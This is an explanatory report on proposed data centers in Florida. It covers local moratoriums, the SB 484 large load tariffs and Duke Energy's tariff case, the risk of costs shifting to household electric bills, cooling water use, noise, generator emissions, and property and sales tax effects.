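Less is known about Project Jarvis in St. Lucie County, on the Atlantic coast. Busch, of 1000 Friends of Florida, wrote in May that the county was considering the project and that it could need as much electricity as a city of a million people. Published reports do not give a firm figure in megawatts.

Jarvis may be another name for the Sentinel Grove Technology Park, a large data center campus planned for former citrus groves outside Fort Pierce. Hoodline's *Mega Data Farm Outside Fort Pierce Slams Brakes As AI Crackdown Looms* (2026) reports that Sentinel Grove's developer withdrew its land-use application by March 1, while legislators were still debating the state's data center bills. If they are the same project, the county may have been expecting a new application when Busch wrote. St. Lucie does not appear to have adopted a moratorium, so a new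 application would go through ordinary review. Nothing suggests that the developer has vested rights or suitable zoning.

In Citrus County, the Deltona Corporation wanted to rezone nearly 800 acres near Holder to expand an industrial park. According to Tampa Bay 28's *Citrus County moves toward data center pause as concerns grow*, the rezoning could have allowed data centers, but nobody had publicly announced one. The site therefore has no published electricity demand.

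None of the usual exceptions clearly protected the Holder project. The company behind it, Deltona, needed a rezoning, and the county's pause blocked rezonings for data centers. Deltona withdrew its applications, which may have been because of the pause, strong opposition from residents, or both.

### How many projects the pauses have halted

The pauses have not clearly halted any of these six projects. Holder is the only one that a moratorium may have helped to stop.

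| Project | Size | Latest known status | Effect of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auburndale | 350 MW, possibly 700 MW later | Company submitted conversion plans in November | Exempt under the city's proposal because existing zoning allows the use |
| Fort Meade | 1,200 MW | City approved an agreement in April; state permits were still outstanding | No pause appears to apply; the agreement may protect the project from a later one |
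| DeSoto | Up to 4,000 MW of generation on 1,300 acres | Setback on October 28 | Pending rezonings exempt because of the cut-off date |
| Tango | Nearly 700,000 square feet of data center space | Staff approved the larger size on October 7 | Has not stopped the project, which relies on approvals from 2016 |
| Jarvis | Load of a city of a million people | Unclear; possibly withdrawn | No county pause appears to apply |
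| Holder | Nearly 800 acres; no power figure | Company withdrew its applications | Covered by the county's pause |

Ordinary votes and public opposition have had a clearer effect on large proposals than moratoriums have. One such vote blocked Tango's full expansion. WUSF reported in early June that a developer had withdrawn plans for a 600,000-square-foot data center in Lakeland one day after more than 50 residents attended a City Commission meeting to oppose it. The city only began working toward a pause later that month.

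The clearest case of a moratorium stopping a known project is Miltenberger's 19.9 MW building in Pasco. The projects in Auburndale, Fort Meade and DeSoto could together reach about 5,900 MW, almost 300 times as much. The pauses may also have discouraged companies from proposing data centers at all, but that is much harder to measure.

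## Would new data centers raise Floridians' electric bills?

They could, depending mostly on whether each data center pays the full cost of serving it. SB 484 requires the largest ones to do so, but the utilities and the Public Service Commission (PSC) still have to turn that requirement into prices and contracts. The first attempt, by Duke Energy Florida, led to a long dispute. Studies from other states have had mixed results.

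### How a data center's costs reach other customers

A regulated utility charges rates that cover the cost of running the system and paying off its plants and power lines over their lifetimes, plus a profit for the investors who financed them. The PSC reviews this total in a rate case every few years. A cost-of-service study then divides it among classes of customers, such as households, small businesses and factories, partly according to how much each class uses when demand peaks.

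If a data center needs a new power plant, the utility pays to build it and recovers the money over decades. Other customers pay more if the utility charges the data center too little, or if the data center uses much less electricity than it forecast or closes before the utility recovers its investment. People in the industry call this cost shifting.

A data center can also lower other people's bills. Much of what a utility spends on lines, substations and existing plants stays the same however much electricity it sells. If a data center pays more than the costs it adds, the extra money covers part of those fixed costs.

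How regulators divide costs affects household bills even when no data center is involved. A Tampa Electric rate increase that took effect in January 2025 shifted costs from large companies to households and smaller businesses, according to Axios' *Florida commission won't reconsider Tampa Electric's rate hikes* (2025). The utility's 775,000 residential customers began paying at least $109 more a year.

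### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a utility's only customers are one million households. A data center asks for service, and the utility spends $400 million on a power plant and $100 million on lines to provide it. The utility recovers that $500 million evenly over 20 years, or $25 million a year. Fuel and maintenance add $15 million a year if the data center uses all the electricity it forecast, so serving it costs $40 million a year. These figures are invented and leave out interest and profit, which would make the real cost higher.

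| What happens | Data center pays each year | Yearly cost | Effect on each household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays its full cost | $40 million | $40 million | None |
| Its price is too low | $30 million | $40 million | $10 more |
| It uses half the forecast and pays only for what it uses | $20 million | $32.5 million | $12.50 more |
| It pays more than its cost | $46 million | $40 million | $6 less |
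| It leaves after five years and pays no exit fee | Nothing | $25 million | $25 more, for 15 years |

In the last case, the data center closes after the utility has recovered $125 million of its $500 million. The utility no longer buys fuel for the site, but it still has to recover the other $375 million, and only from households. The loss would be smaller if other customers needed the plant, which is quite likely in a growing state. Lines built to one remote site would be harder to reuse.

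### What SB 484 requires

The Legislature's remedy is a new section of Florida's utility law, *Large load tariffs for public electric utilities* (Florida Senate, 2026). In it, legislators found that customers with uniquely large loads impose a "disproportionate risk" on everyone else. Each utility's tariff must therefore "reasonably ensure" that every large load customer bears its own full cost of service, including connections, additional transmission lines and power plants, operations and maintenance. Other customers must not bear the risk that a data center fails to pay.

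The 50 MW test uses a 15-minute average, so the rules would apply to a site that usually draws 45 MW but expects to average 51 MW for 15 minutes on a hot afternoon. A customer cannot avoid the rules by splitting the load at one location into several smaller connections.

The law lets the PSC approve several common tools for protecting other customers, which address different parts of the problem:

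- **Price:** The utility can charge for the highest demand a customer places on the system, as well as for the energy it uses. It can add a charge for new power plants and require the customer to help pay for construction.
- **Lower use than forecast:** Under a take-or-pay clause, the customer pays for the capacity in its contract whether it uses it or not. A minimum load factor similarly assumes a certain level of steady use.
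- **Early departure:** The utility can require a minimum contract period, exit fees and financial guarantees.

A contract may not prevent a utility from reducing or interrupting a large load customer's supply in an emergency to keep the grid stable or limit a wider outage. The law does not require utilities to cut off data centers first. Utilities also may not knowingly serve large load customers tied to certain foreign countries.

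Each investor-owned electric utility had until October 1, 2026, to file a tariff that complied with these rules. The tariffs did not automatically take effect on that date.

### Duke Energy Florida's plan

Duke first proposed a large load tariff in September 2025, before SB 484 existed, with a separate rate for these customers. It withdrew that proposal after legislators passed the bill. Its new petition, filed on April 22, 2026, kept most of the contract terms but removed the separate rate. Large data centers would instead pay one of two existing business rates until Duke proposed a new one.

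The Florida Public Service Commission's *Prehearing Order* (2026) sets out the main terms and each side's arguments:

- **Contract:** A customer would sign up for 20 years.
- **Minimum charges:** It would pay for at least 75 to 85 percent of its contracted capacity. At 80 percent, a data center that reserved 100 MW but used only 30 MW would still pay for 80 MW.
- **Connection:** It would pay the full estimated cost of extending service in advance, and could get some of that money back over time.
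- **Exit:** It would have to give two years' notice. If it left after service began, it would owe three years of minimum bills, plus the remaining value of the connection equipment less any refund it was still due.
- **Collateral:** It would secure its obligations with cash, a letter of credit or a guarantee from its parent company. The amount would depend partly on its credit.

Large customers would also pay a nonrefundable "system impact fee", according to the *Memorandum* (2026) in which Florida Public Service Commission staff advised the commissioners on the case. Those already on Duke's system at the end of 2025 would be exempt from the new terms.

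These terms would reduce the loss in the invented example but not eliminate it. If the data center left after five years, its payments should cover the lines, but the utility would still have $300 million to recover on the power plant. Suppose the minimum bill covered 80 percent of the plant's yearly cost of $20 million. Three years of minimum bills would bring in $48 million and leave $252 million, or about $17 per household each year for 15 years. Two years' notice would give the utility time to find another use for the plant, so the loss might be smaller.

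### The objections to it

The Office of Public Counsel, which represents utility customers before the PSC, asked the commissioners to reject the plan. Its head, Walt Trierweiler, told them at the August hearing that the plan "doesn't attempt to comply with the most basic provisions" of the new law (DiGangi, 2026, *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers*). The office's most specific objection concerns new power plants. Duke conceded that the advance payment for construction does not cover them, although SB 484 requires large load customers to pay for additional generation. The office wants these customers to pay every cost the utility incurs because of them.

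Florida Rising, an advocacy group, objected to the existing rates. It said Duke's last cost study showed that customers on those rates already pay less than it costs to serve them, while households and small businesses pay more than their share. If so, adding data centers to those rates would widen the gap. The group also said the collateral would guarantee only 10 percent of the exit payment. In the example above, the collateral would cover about $5 million of the $48 million if the data center's owner went bankrupt.

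Duke replied that existing customers are fully protected for now because a 2024 settlement freezes its base rates through 2027. If serving a data center before 2028 cost more than the center paid, Duke's shareholders would absorb the difference. The company promised to file a new rate for large customers by the first quarter of 2027, to take effect on January 1, 2028. It also pointed out that the tools listed in the law are optional.

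The rate freeze offers little protection against data center costs because Duke does not expect to serve a large load customer before the freeze ends. The costs that worry the Public Counsel would arise later, when a new cost study divides them among Duke's customers. The 2027 rate case will therefore affect household bills more than the present one, unless the PSC orders Duke to propose a new rate sooner.

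Duke is right that the law leaves open how utilities charge data centers, but the charges must still recover the full cost of service. Food & Water Watch's *FL PSC Punts on Ratepayer Protection by Considering Duke's Data Center Loophole* overstates the law by saying it requires a new rate class for data centers. The statute doesn't expressly require one. A utility could in principle comply by combining an existing rate with additional charges, if together they recovered the full cost, but Duke has not shown that its existing rates would do so.

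Large industrial customers including Nucor, a steelmaker, and PCS Phosphate, a fertilizer producer, supported the plan because they considered it a reasonable way to protect other customers. They also wanted their own plants excluded from the new terms, and the exemption for existing customers would exclude them.

### What the PSC has decided

The Florida Public Service Commission suspended Duke's tariff on June 2 to give staff time to examine it, according to its *Vote Sheet* (2026) for that day. On July 7 it refused a request from the Public Counsel and Florida Rising to dismiss the petition, according to that meeting's *Vote Sheet* (2026). Neither vote settled whether the plan complied with SB 484. The refusal meant only that the commissioners wanted to hear evidence first.

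They did so on August 25. Meszaros (2026), in *Florida utility regulators will decide if Duke Energy's data center tariff protects*, reported that consumer advocates said household bills could rise substantially, while Duke said its shareholders would pay if a data center could not cover its costs. Payne (2026), in *New state law to protect consumers from data center costs*, called the case the law's first test. By October 20, the PSC had received more than 4,400 public comments, most of them against rate increases by Duke and Florida Power & Light.

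In October, PSC staff recommended changes to three parts of the plan:

- **Interruptible customers:** Duke counted only "firm" load toward the 50 MW threshold, meaning load it has no right to interrupt. A 100 MW data center that agreed to interruptions could therefore escape the new terms, although SB 484 makes no such distinction.
- **Private negotiations:** Duke could change "non-material" terms for a customer without the PSC's approval, and Duke would decide which unlisted terms counted as non-material.
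- **Collateral:** Staff also wanted a different security requirement.

Staff told the commissioners they could approve the tariff, reject it, or reject it and let Duke file a modified version. The commissioners were due to decide on November 3, but it is unclear how they voted. Their decision would also guide other utilities, though those utilities had to file their own tariffs a month earlier.

### Florida Power & Light, Tampa Electric and the others

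Florida Power & Light (FPL), the state's largest utility, already had large load tariffs before SB 484, as part of a 2025 settlement of its general rate case. The tariffs put heavy users such as data centers on long-term contracts with penalties for leaving early, according to NewsRadio 92.3. FPL says this will keep other customers from paying the cost of attracting large ones.

The same settlement raised FPL's rates, so people can easily blame data centers for increases that had other causes. The Public Counsel and several advocacy groups asked the PSC to reconsider. Three commissioners unanimously refused in April 2026, and the challenge was to go to the Florida Supreme Court (Williams, 2026, *Florida Public Service Commission says it won't reconsider FPL rate hike case*). If the court overturned the whole settlement, the PSC might have to revisit the large load tariffs too.

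Tampa Electric and other Florida power companies had submitted their plans to the PSC by October 2, according to *TECO files state plan to protect power customers from data centers* (Arradondo, 2026). It is unclear whether the PSC has ruled on any of them. Because a data center can pay a fair rate for five years and still leave a large debt behind, the exit terms and collateral in any ruling will deserve as much attention as the price.

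Regulators elsewhere have approved similar protections with some reluctance. In October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, accepted rules that Duke's sister company in the Carolinas had proposed for large electricity users. Commissioner David Rosner called the rules' protections "meaningful, if imperfect" and said consumer protections were "inadequate across the country", according to Howland (2026), in *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*.

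### City-owned utilities and cooperatives

SB 484's tariff rules apply only to a "public utility", which under Florida law excludes utilities owned by cities or by their own customers. The PSC has some authority over how a city utility's charges differ between classes of customers, but the Lakeland City Commission, for example, decides how much customers of city-owned Lakeland Electric pay. Lakeland can adopt long contracts, minimum charges and exit fees for data centers, but SB 484 does not require it to.

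A data center is also a bigger financial risk for a small utility. If the utility in the invented example had 100,000 households instead of a million, the data center's departure after five years would cost each of them $250 a year instead of $25. Voters in Lakeland can remove commissioners who accept a bad contract, but Lakeland Electric's customers outside the city limits cannot vote in city elections.

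The Withlacoochee River Electric Cooperative serves part of Pasco County, and a board elected by its members sets its rates. Two identical data centers in the county could therefore face different rules, depending on whether the cooperative or an investor-owned utility served them.

### What studies elsewhere have found

The most reassuring evidence comes from *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mainly at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They compared changes in prices and electricity use across states from 2019 to 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where use grew more. A 10 percent increase in a state's electricity use was associated with an average price about 0.6 cents per kWh lower. For an average Florida household, that difference would be about $6.60 a month.

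The result is a correlation, and part of it may come from how the average price is calculated. Large customers normally pay less per kWh than households, so adding them lowers the average even if no household's rate changes. Suppose households in a state buy 90 kWh at 15 cents each, and a new data center buys 10 kWh at 8 cents each. The average price drops to 14.3 cents, but households still pay 15. The researchers cautioned that the pattern might not continue if new supply became scarce or expensive.

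*Tailored for Scale* (2025), a study by the consulting firm E3, reached a similar conclusion about individual sites. It compared what Amazon's data centers paid with the cost of serving them and estimated that a typical 100 MW site produced a surplus of about $3.4 million in 2025, which could reduce other customers' bills. Amazon commissioned the study and has an obvious interest in the result. A surplus at sites with favorable contracts also does not mean that every data center covers the cost of serving it.

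Evidence from the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, however, suggests that data centers can raise electric bills. PJM, the grid operator there, holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, recalculated the 2025–26 auction without existing and expected data centers. It concluded in 2025 that they accounted for about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total cost. Demand had grown faster than supply, so the price rose for all electricity users in the region, including those far from any data center.

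The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reviewed utilities' transmission projects in seven PJM states and reported in 2025 that customers in general would pay about $4.3 billion for data center connections approved in the previous year. A strict connection charge could assign these costs to the data centers.

Virginia has more data centers than any other state. Its legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that existing rates divided costs fairly. But it expected growing demand to require expensive new construction that could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion Energy household's bill by 2040. The Public Counsel's expert submitted a JLARC report as an exhibit in the Duke case.

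These results are compatible. Data centers can lower rates while a utility has spare capacity and raise them once it has to build expensive plants. Florida has no auction like PJM's, and its main utilities own most of their plants and charge PSC-approved rates, so a sudden regional price jump is less likely. Virginia's forecast is probably a better guide to the long-term risk, because Dominion also owns plants and has a state regulator. The forecast's dollar figures would not apply directly to Florida, which has far fewer data centers.

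SB 484 requires a study by July 2027 that covers effects on energy costs and rates, according to the Florida Senate. The study could be finished in time to be used in Duke's rate case.

### What a tariff cannot prevent

A large load tariff governs a particular customer's bill, but it cannot control the price of natural gas, which produces about three-quarters of Florida's electricity. Florida's investor-owned utilities pass fuel costs to customers through a separate charge that the PSC normally adjusts each year. If data centers in Georgia, Texas and Virginia push up demand for gas, Floridians could pay more even if nobody builds a data center in Florida.

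Utilities across the country are also competing for gas turbines and transformers, so a Florida utility that needs a turbine to replace an old plant has to pay the market price. A data center with its own power plant, as Donalds proposes, would keep many costs out of the utility's rates, but it would still compete for gas and turbines.

SB 484 leaves another gap because its threshold applies to each location separately. A company with five 40 MW data centers in different towns would use 200 MW without being a large load customer anywhere. It would pay ordinary business rates unless the utility chose stricter terms. Those rates may cover the full cost of serving the five sites, but the law does not guarantee it.

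Utilities can also build for data centers that never arrive. Developers often propose the same project to several utilities while they look for the best site, which makes demand forecasts too high. A tariff's exit fees apply only to companies that have signed a contract. If a utility builds a plant based on a forecast and the customers go elsewhere, the PSC has to decide how much of the cost the utility's other customers should pay.

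## What would data centers do to water, neighbors and local budgets?

A data center's water use depends largely on its cooling system, and some systems use almost no water but more electricity. Noise is a real problem for some close neighbors, but there is little evidence about data centers' effects on house prices and health. A large site can pay a lot of property tax but creates few permanent jobs. Florida had no large-scale data centers yet when the Tampa Bay Times (2026) covered the issue in March, so nearly all the evidence comes from other states.

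### Evaporative and closed-loop cooling

A data center has to move its servers' heat outdoors. An evaporative system does this with cooling towers, where some of the water turns to vapor and carries heat away. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator regularly drains some and adds fresh water.

The closed-loop designs that use the least water have air-cooled chillers, which move heat from the recirculating liquid to the outside air, much as a home air conditioner does. These designs use more electricity because the chillers run compressors.

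The term "closed-loop" can be misleading because it may describe only the pipes inside the building. A site can circulate sealed liquid past its chips and still send the heat to a cooling tower that evaporates water, so counties need to ask how the heat leaves the building.

Basic physics gives a rough upper figure for evaporation. For a site that uses 50 MW around the clock:

- 50 MW × 24 hours = 1,200 megawatt-hours of heat a day
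- Evaporating about 390 gallons of water removes one megawatt-hour of heat
- 1,200 × 390 = about 470,000 gallons a day

If the operator drains one gallon for every three that evaporate, the site needs about 620,000 gallons of water a day. That would supply about 2,000 households at 300 gallons each, the Environmental Protection Agency's figure for an average family. The site would use as much electricity as 33,000 Florida homes, so even with evaporative cooling it would add much more to electricity demand than to water demand.

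Air-cooled chillers avoid nearly all of that water use but need more electricity. If they needed 5 MW more than the towers, a gas power plant with its own cooling tower would evaporate about 24,000 gallons of water a day to supply it, at roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. The switch would still save most of the water, but it would increase the power bill and demand on the grid.

Florida's humidity limits the options for cooling a data center. In a dry climate, an operator can cool servers with outside air for much of the year and evaporate a little water on hot days. Humid air absorbs less vapor, so a Florida site will probably need chillers for most of the year, with or without cooling towers.

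### Why the estimates range from thousands to millions of gallons

The Tampa Bay Times reported that hyperscale data centers can use millions of gallons of water a day. Google's site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, for example, consumed about a billion gallons in 2024, or 2.7 million a day. Google says its data centers average about 450,000 gallons a day. But a 2024 study by JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, found that most data centers in the state used no more water than a large office building.

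Developers' estimates for three Florida projects are far below what full evaporative cooling would require:

| Project | Size | Evaporation at full power, gallons a day | Developer's estimate, gallons a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Branch, Pasco | 19.9 MW | About 190,000 | About 550 |
| Auburndale | 350 MW at first | About 3.3 million | 4,665 |
| Fort Meade | 1,200 MW | About 11 million | At least 50,000 |

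These estimates can be right only if the sites release nearly all their heat without evaporating water. Counties can make the cooling method a condition of approval. Otherwise, an operator could promise air-cooled chillers and later add evaporative cooling towers to save electricity.

Estimates of data center water use differ partly because they count different things. Some cover a single building and others a whole campus, and some add the water that power plants use. Some are yearly averages, but peak use can be several times higher if the operator uses evaporative cooling only in hot weather. Public water systems need the peak figure because their pipes and pumps have to meet demand on the hottest day.

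### The aquifer and the 2026 drought

The Floridan aquifer, a layer of porous limestone, is the main source of drinking water in north and central Florida. Heavy pumping can reduce the flow of springs, dry out wetlands and draw in salt water near the coast. Planners for the area around Orlando, which includes Polk County, concluded in 2020 that the region could sustainably pump about 760 million gallons of groundwater a day, less than they expected it to need by 2040. If the Fort Meade project cooled its equipment by evaporating groundwater, it would use about 1.5 percent of that limit.

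Pasco's "Extreme Water Shortage" order in June was at the third of four levels in Florida's system for managing droughts. Such orders typically limit lawn watering to one day a week. One Pasco resident compared lawns with data centers, but whether that is fair depends on the cooling system. Putting half an inch of water on a 5,000-square-foot lawn takes about 1,560 gallons. In a week, a 50 MW evaporative site would use enough water for about 2,100 such lawns to be watered once. The Double Branch developer's latest estimate is 200,000 gallons a year, enough to water about 130 lawns once.

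A data center that uses evaporative cooling would also need a lot of water in spring, when central Florida is often hot and dry and households face the tightest limits on water use. Unlike lawn watering, cooling can't stop during a drought unless the servers shut down. A county could require data centers to have backup chillers, stored water or reclaimed water for droughts.

Pasco residents also asked about cooling chemicals. Closed loops usually contain corrosion inhibitors and sometimes antifreeze, while cooling towers need chemicals to control bacteria. These liquids can cause harm if an operator dumps them, but a sewer utility can require treatment before accepting them. The risk at a particular site depends on which chemicals it uses and where it would drain them.

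### How SB 484's water permit works

Under SB 484, a water management district must refuse a large-scale data center its own water permit if the proposed use would harm local water resources or if local rules prohibit it. But the permit "shall be issued" if the data center meets the law's other tests, which are essentially those Florida already applied to other water users. A district therefore cannot reject a data center just because it is unpopular or because someone else might later want the water.

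The larger changes are in the procedure:

- **Hearing:** The required hearing applies however little water the data center requests.
- **Disclosure:** An applicant that requests an average of 100,000 gallons a day or more must list every source, use and loss of water. It must also submit a conservation plan that includes leak detection and the recycling of cooling water.
- **Changes:** A large-scale data center that wants to modify its permit must go through the process for an initial application, even for a small change. Other users can sometimes get a change of less than 100,000 gallons a day without a hearing.

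The Capitolist's *Legislature Approves Bill Placing Regulations on Data Centers* (2026) ties the hearing to requests of at least 100,000 gallons, but the enacted text applies that threshold only to the disclosures and the conservation plan. A site with air-cooled chillers could easily stay below 100,000 gallons and would still face a public hearing.

Treating changes as new applications makes it harder for companies to expand gradually. A company that got a permit for 50,000 gallons a day and later wanted 60,000 would have to make its case in public again.

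A data center must use reclaimed water only if a supply line reaches its property. An applicant could therefore avoid the requirement by choosing land without a line, unless local zoning steered data centers toward land that has one.

Florence gives an example from Putnam County, where land for sale adjoins a wastewater plant that already sprays treated water on a field. The county wants to expand the plant by 450,000 gallons a day. A 50 MW data center would evaporate close to that amount, so a single site could use nearly all the added supply. That might be a good use of water the county would otherwise spray on a field, but it would leave little for other customers.

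If a data center buys public water instead, the local utility has to decide whether it can supply the site within its own permit, and the county can require the same disclosures through zoning.

### Noise from fans and generators

Most of the constant noise comes from fans and chillers on the roof or beside the building. Decibels (dB) are a logarithmic scale, so a rise of 10 dB means ten times the sound energy but seems about twice as loud. Most local rules use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which give less weight to the low frequencies that people hear poorly.

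Distance helps less than people may expect. Suppose 20 chillers stand together, each producing 70 dBA at 50 feet. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores walls, trees and the loss of sound in the air:

- 20 identical chillers add 13 dB, for a total of 83 dBA at 50 feet.
- Each doubling of distance removes about 6 dB.
- At 500 feet, the level is about 63 dBA.
- At 1,600 feet, it is about 53 dBA.

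The World Health Organization's European office recommended in 2009 that average outdoor noise at night stay below 40 dB. In this example, the noise would exceed that level even at homes 1,600 feet away, so the 500-foot setback in HB 1007, the House's unsuccessful bill, would not have been enough on its own. Quieter fans and sound barriers could reduce the noise much more cheaply than buying a mile of empty land, but the developer would need to plan for them before construction.

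Few researchers have published independent measurements of noise outside large data centers. Reports of up to 96 dBA describe noise inside server rooms, which endangers workers rather than neighbors. Some of the worst complaints come from cryptocurrency mines, such as one near Granbury, Texas, where a constable recorded levels above the state's 85 dB limit. Those mines often use large open-air fans for cooling, so their noise is a poor guide to how loud an enclosed data center would be.

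JLARC's study found that noise from Virginia's data centers was generally too quiet to damage hearing, but that the constant sound bothered some people living nearby. An A-weighted noise limit can miss this problem because it discounts a 100-hertz hum by about 19 dB. Counties can set separate limits for low frequencies and require both a noise forecast before approval and measurements after the site opens.

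Backup generators are louder but normally run only for short tests, which operators can schedule for weekday afternoons. After a hurricane, though, dozens might run for days while neighbors without power have their windows open.

### Generator emissions and health

Most backup generators burn diesel, which produces nitrogen oxides and fine particles that can worsen asthma and heart disease. Federal rules generally allow an emergency generator to run for up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, with no limit on its use in emergencies.

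Emissions from backup generators depend heavily on the type of engine. If 60 MW of generators ran at full power for 50 hours a year, they would produce 3 million kWh. Under the federal limit for ordinary large emergency engines, they could emit about 19 metric tons of nitrogen oxides and related hydrocarbons. Generators that met the strictest federal standard would emit about 2 metric tons of nitrogen oxides. A county could ask for cleaner engines to reduce pollution during power outages.

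Researchers disagree about how much harm existing generators cause. JLARC found that data centers in Northern Virginia produced less than 4 percent of the region's nitrogen oxide emissions and a much smaller share of its particle emissions. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the region's generators would cause 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms a year and total health costs of $220 million to $300 million. It used a federal air pollution model and assumed that the generators emitted 10 percent of what their permits allowed.

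Both findings could be right, since a small share of regional pollution can affect many people. But the asthma figure is a model estimate, and nobody counted those cases among data center neighbors. The estimated harm is also spread across several states, so the figure is little help in judging the risk to a family living next door.

No published study appears to have followed people who live near data centers and compared their health with that of similar people elsewhere, so claims that living near one causes a particular disease lack direct evidence. Researchers do have good evidence that diesel exhaust is harmful and that noise at night disturbs sleep, so concern about health is reasonable where residents would be exposed to either.

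Unlike backup generators, a data center's own gas power plant would run all year. The DeSoto project could have up to 4 gigawatts of gas turbines. Its emissions would depend mainly on the turbines and their pollution controls, and residents could learn very little about those emissions from studies of backup generators.

### House prices

Researchers at George Mason University examined 2023 home sales in Northern Virginia, adjusting for differences between the homes. They found no sign that being near a data center lowered prices, and homes closer to one tended to sell for more.

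This result should reassure people who fear a general fall in home prices, but it cannot show that data centers raise prices. Developers build near highways, fiber-optic cables and jobs, which also make homes more valuable. A regional average can also hide losses at a few homes that face the chillers. A better test would compare prices before and after a project's announcement, both near the site and in similar neighborhoods farther away.

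Power plants are a more worrying comparison. In *The Effect of Power Plants on Local Housing Values and Rents*, Davis (2011) used census data to study neighborhoods near large plants that opened in the 1990s. Housing values and rents within two miles fell by 3 to 7 percent relative to similar areas. A 5 percent drop would reduce the value of a $400,000 home by $20,000. The finding applies best to data centers that generate their own power.

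Florida has no comparable sales to study yet. The large sites proposed there are often in rural areas, where data centers would contrast more with their surroundings than they do in suburban Virginia.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

JLARC estimated that construction of a typical 250,000-square-foot data center in Virginia takes 12 to 18 months and employs about 1,500 workers at its peak. Once open, the data center employs about 50 people full time, around half of them contractors. The construction jobs may go to specialized crews from outside the county, who spend money locally but then leave.

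A county that keeps approving data centers can support construction jobs for years. JLARC estimates that the industry contributes about 74,000 jobs a year to Virginia's economy. Most come from construction, and the total includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages. A Florida county with one project is unlikely to see similar results. Fifty well-paid jobs would help a small rural county, but a warehouse or factory on the same land would probably employ more people.

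In Route Fifty's *Data center tax breaks are on the chopping block in some states* (2026), industry representative Dan Diorio said data centers create "significant amounts of jobs" and add to state and local tax revenue. The revenue claim is stronger than the jobs claim, at least in places that tax the equipment.

### Property tax on buildings and equipment

Florida's local governments tax a data center's land and building as real property, and its servers, generators and other equipment as tangible personal property. The equipment can be worth more than the building, but it loses value quickly.

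Suppose a company installs $1 billion of servers, and local taxing bodies together charge $15 per $1,000 of taxable value. If the servers' taxable value starts at $1 billion and falls by $200 million a year, the tax is $15 million in the first year and $3 million in the fifth. The revenue recovers only if new servers replace the old ones, so a county that used the first year's revenue to hire permanent staff could have trouble paying them later.

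The county also does not keep the whole amount, because schools, cities and special districts levy their own taxes. The state's school funding formula can reduce state aid when local property values rise.

Local tax breaks can reduce the benefit further. If local voters have authorized such exemptions, a Florida county or city can exempt a new data center's building and equipment from its own property tax for up to 20 years, twice the usual limit. In *Memo to New Governors and Legislators on Effective Data Center Reform*, LeRoy (2026) wrote that Amazon received an $8 billion property tax abatement for one Indiana campus. LeRoy founded Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, and wants states to prohibit such abatements.

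### Florida's sales-tax exemption

Florida created a sales-tax exemption for data centers in 2017. It covers equipment, infrastructure, electricity and construction materials used exclusively at the data center, according to *Florida Sales Tax Data Center Exemption*. Greenberg Traurig's *Florida Legislature Passes Bill to End Sales Tax Exemption* explains that companies that qualify avoid the state's 6 percent sales tax and local sales taxes.

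Legislators changed the terms in 2025. A new data center now qualifies under these conditions:

- It needs a "critical IT load" of at least 100 MW, up from 15 MW. This means the power capacity for its computing equipment, so the whole site would draw more.
- Its owners and tenants must invest at least $150 million in total.
- The company must apply by June 30, 2037. The earlier deadline was June 30, 2027.

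A company first gets a temporary certificate, which lasts up to five years after construction starts. If it meets the requirements, it can then get a permanent certificate, which the state reviews every five years (Putterman, 2026, *Did FL gov candidate back permanent data center tax breaks?*). Existing data centers below 100 MW lose the exemption at their next review.

With the higher threshold, the tax break now goes only to the largest sites, which residents oppose most often. A 19.9 MW building in Pasco would pay full sales tax, while a site the size of Auburndale's could qualify for the exemption. The 2026 tax package did not change these terms, judging by the summary in the Florida Senate's *HB 7031-E* (2026).

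Nobody seems to know what the exemption will cost Florida. Legislative staff called the cost of the 2025 changes "indeterminate" in the Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2025). Putterman cites a June 2026 Tampa Bay Times report that the state gives data centers "millions" in tax breaks, but one large project could greatly increase the total. The state would forgo $180 million if a company bought $3 billion of exempt equipment, and more each time the company replaced its servers.

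The cost of data center tax breaks can grow quickly, as other states show. Texas loses more than $1 billion a year, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026), and LeRoy lists losses at the same level for Georgia, Ohio and Virginia. Wisconsin expects to forgo $1.5 billion while data centers are being built and another $369 million a year after that, according to E&E News' *Data centers used to be a prize. States are having second thoughts*.

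These figures count as losses only if the companies would have built anyway. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment that received Virginia's exemption would not have come without it. When Virginia's Senate voted to end the exemption this year, Republican Senator Richard Stuart predicted that repeal would not slow construction "one iota" (Diaz and Levy, Associated Press, 2026). The exemption may matter less now than in 2019, because companies now compete for places with enough electricity. But at least 37 states offer incentives, so a state that ends its own still risks losing some projects.

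Florida's exemption has not yet passed a clear test of that kind. At a committee meeting in March 2025, senators asked Jay Collins, who sponsored a bill to remove the application deadline, how many data centers had been built using the incentive. Collins replied that Florida needed to stay competitive, according to Putterman.

### A developer's promise and Loudoun County's results

Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centers and the best evidence that their taxes can pay for public services. The county projected almost $900 million in tax revenue from data centers for fiscal 2025. It cut its property tax rate on homes and other real estate from $1.145 per $100 of value in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025. The lower rate saves the owner of a $600,000 home about $2,000 a year, though rising home values offset some of the savings.

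The Auburndale developer's estimate of $67 million a year is plausible when compared with Loudoun's revenue. The estimate comes to about $190,000 per megawatt for the first 350 MW, while Loudoun's revenue is roughly $225,000 per megawatt, based on the 4 gigawatts of demand that Sarasota's planners cited.

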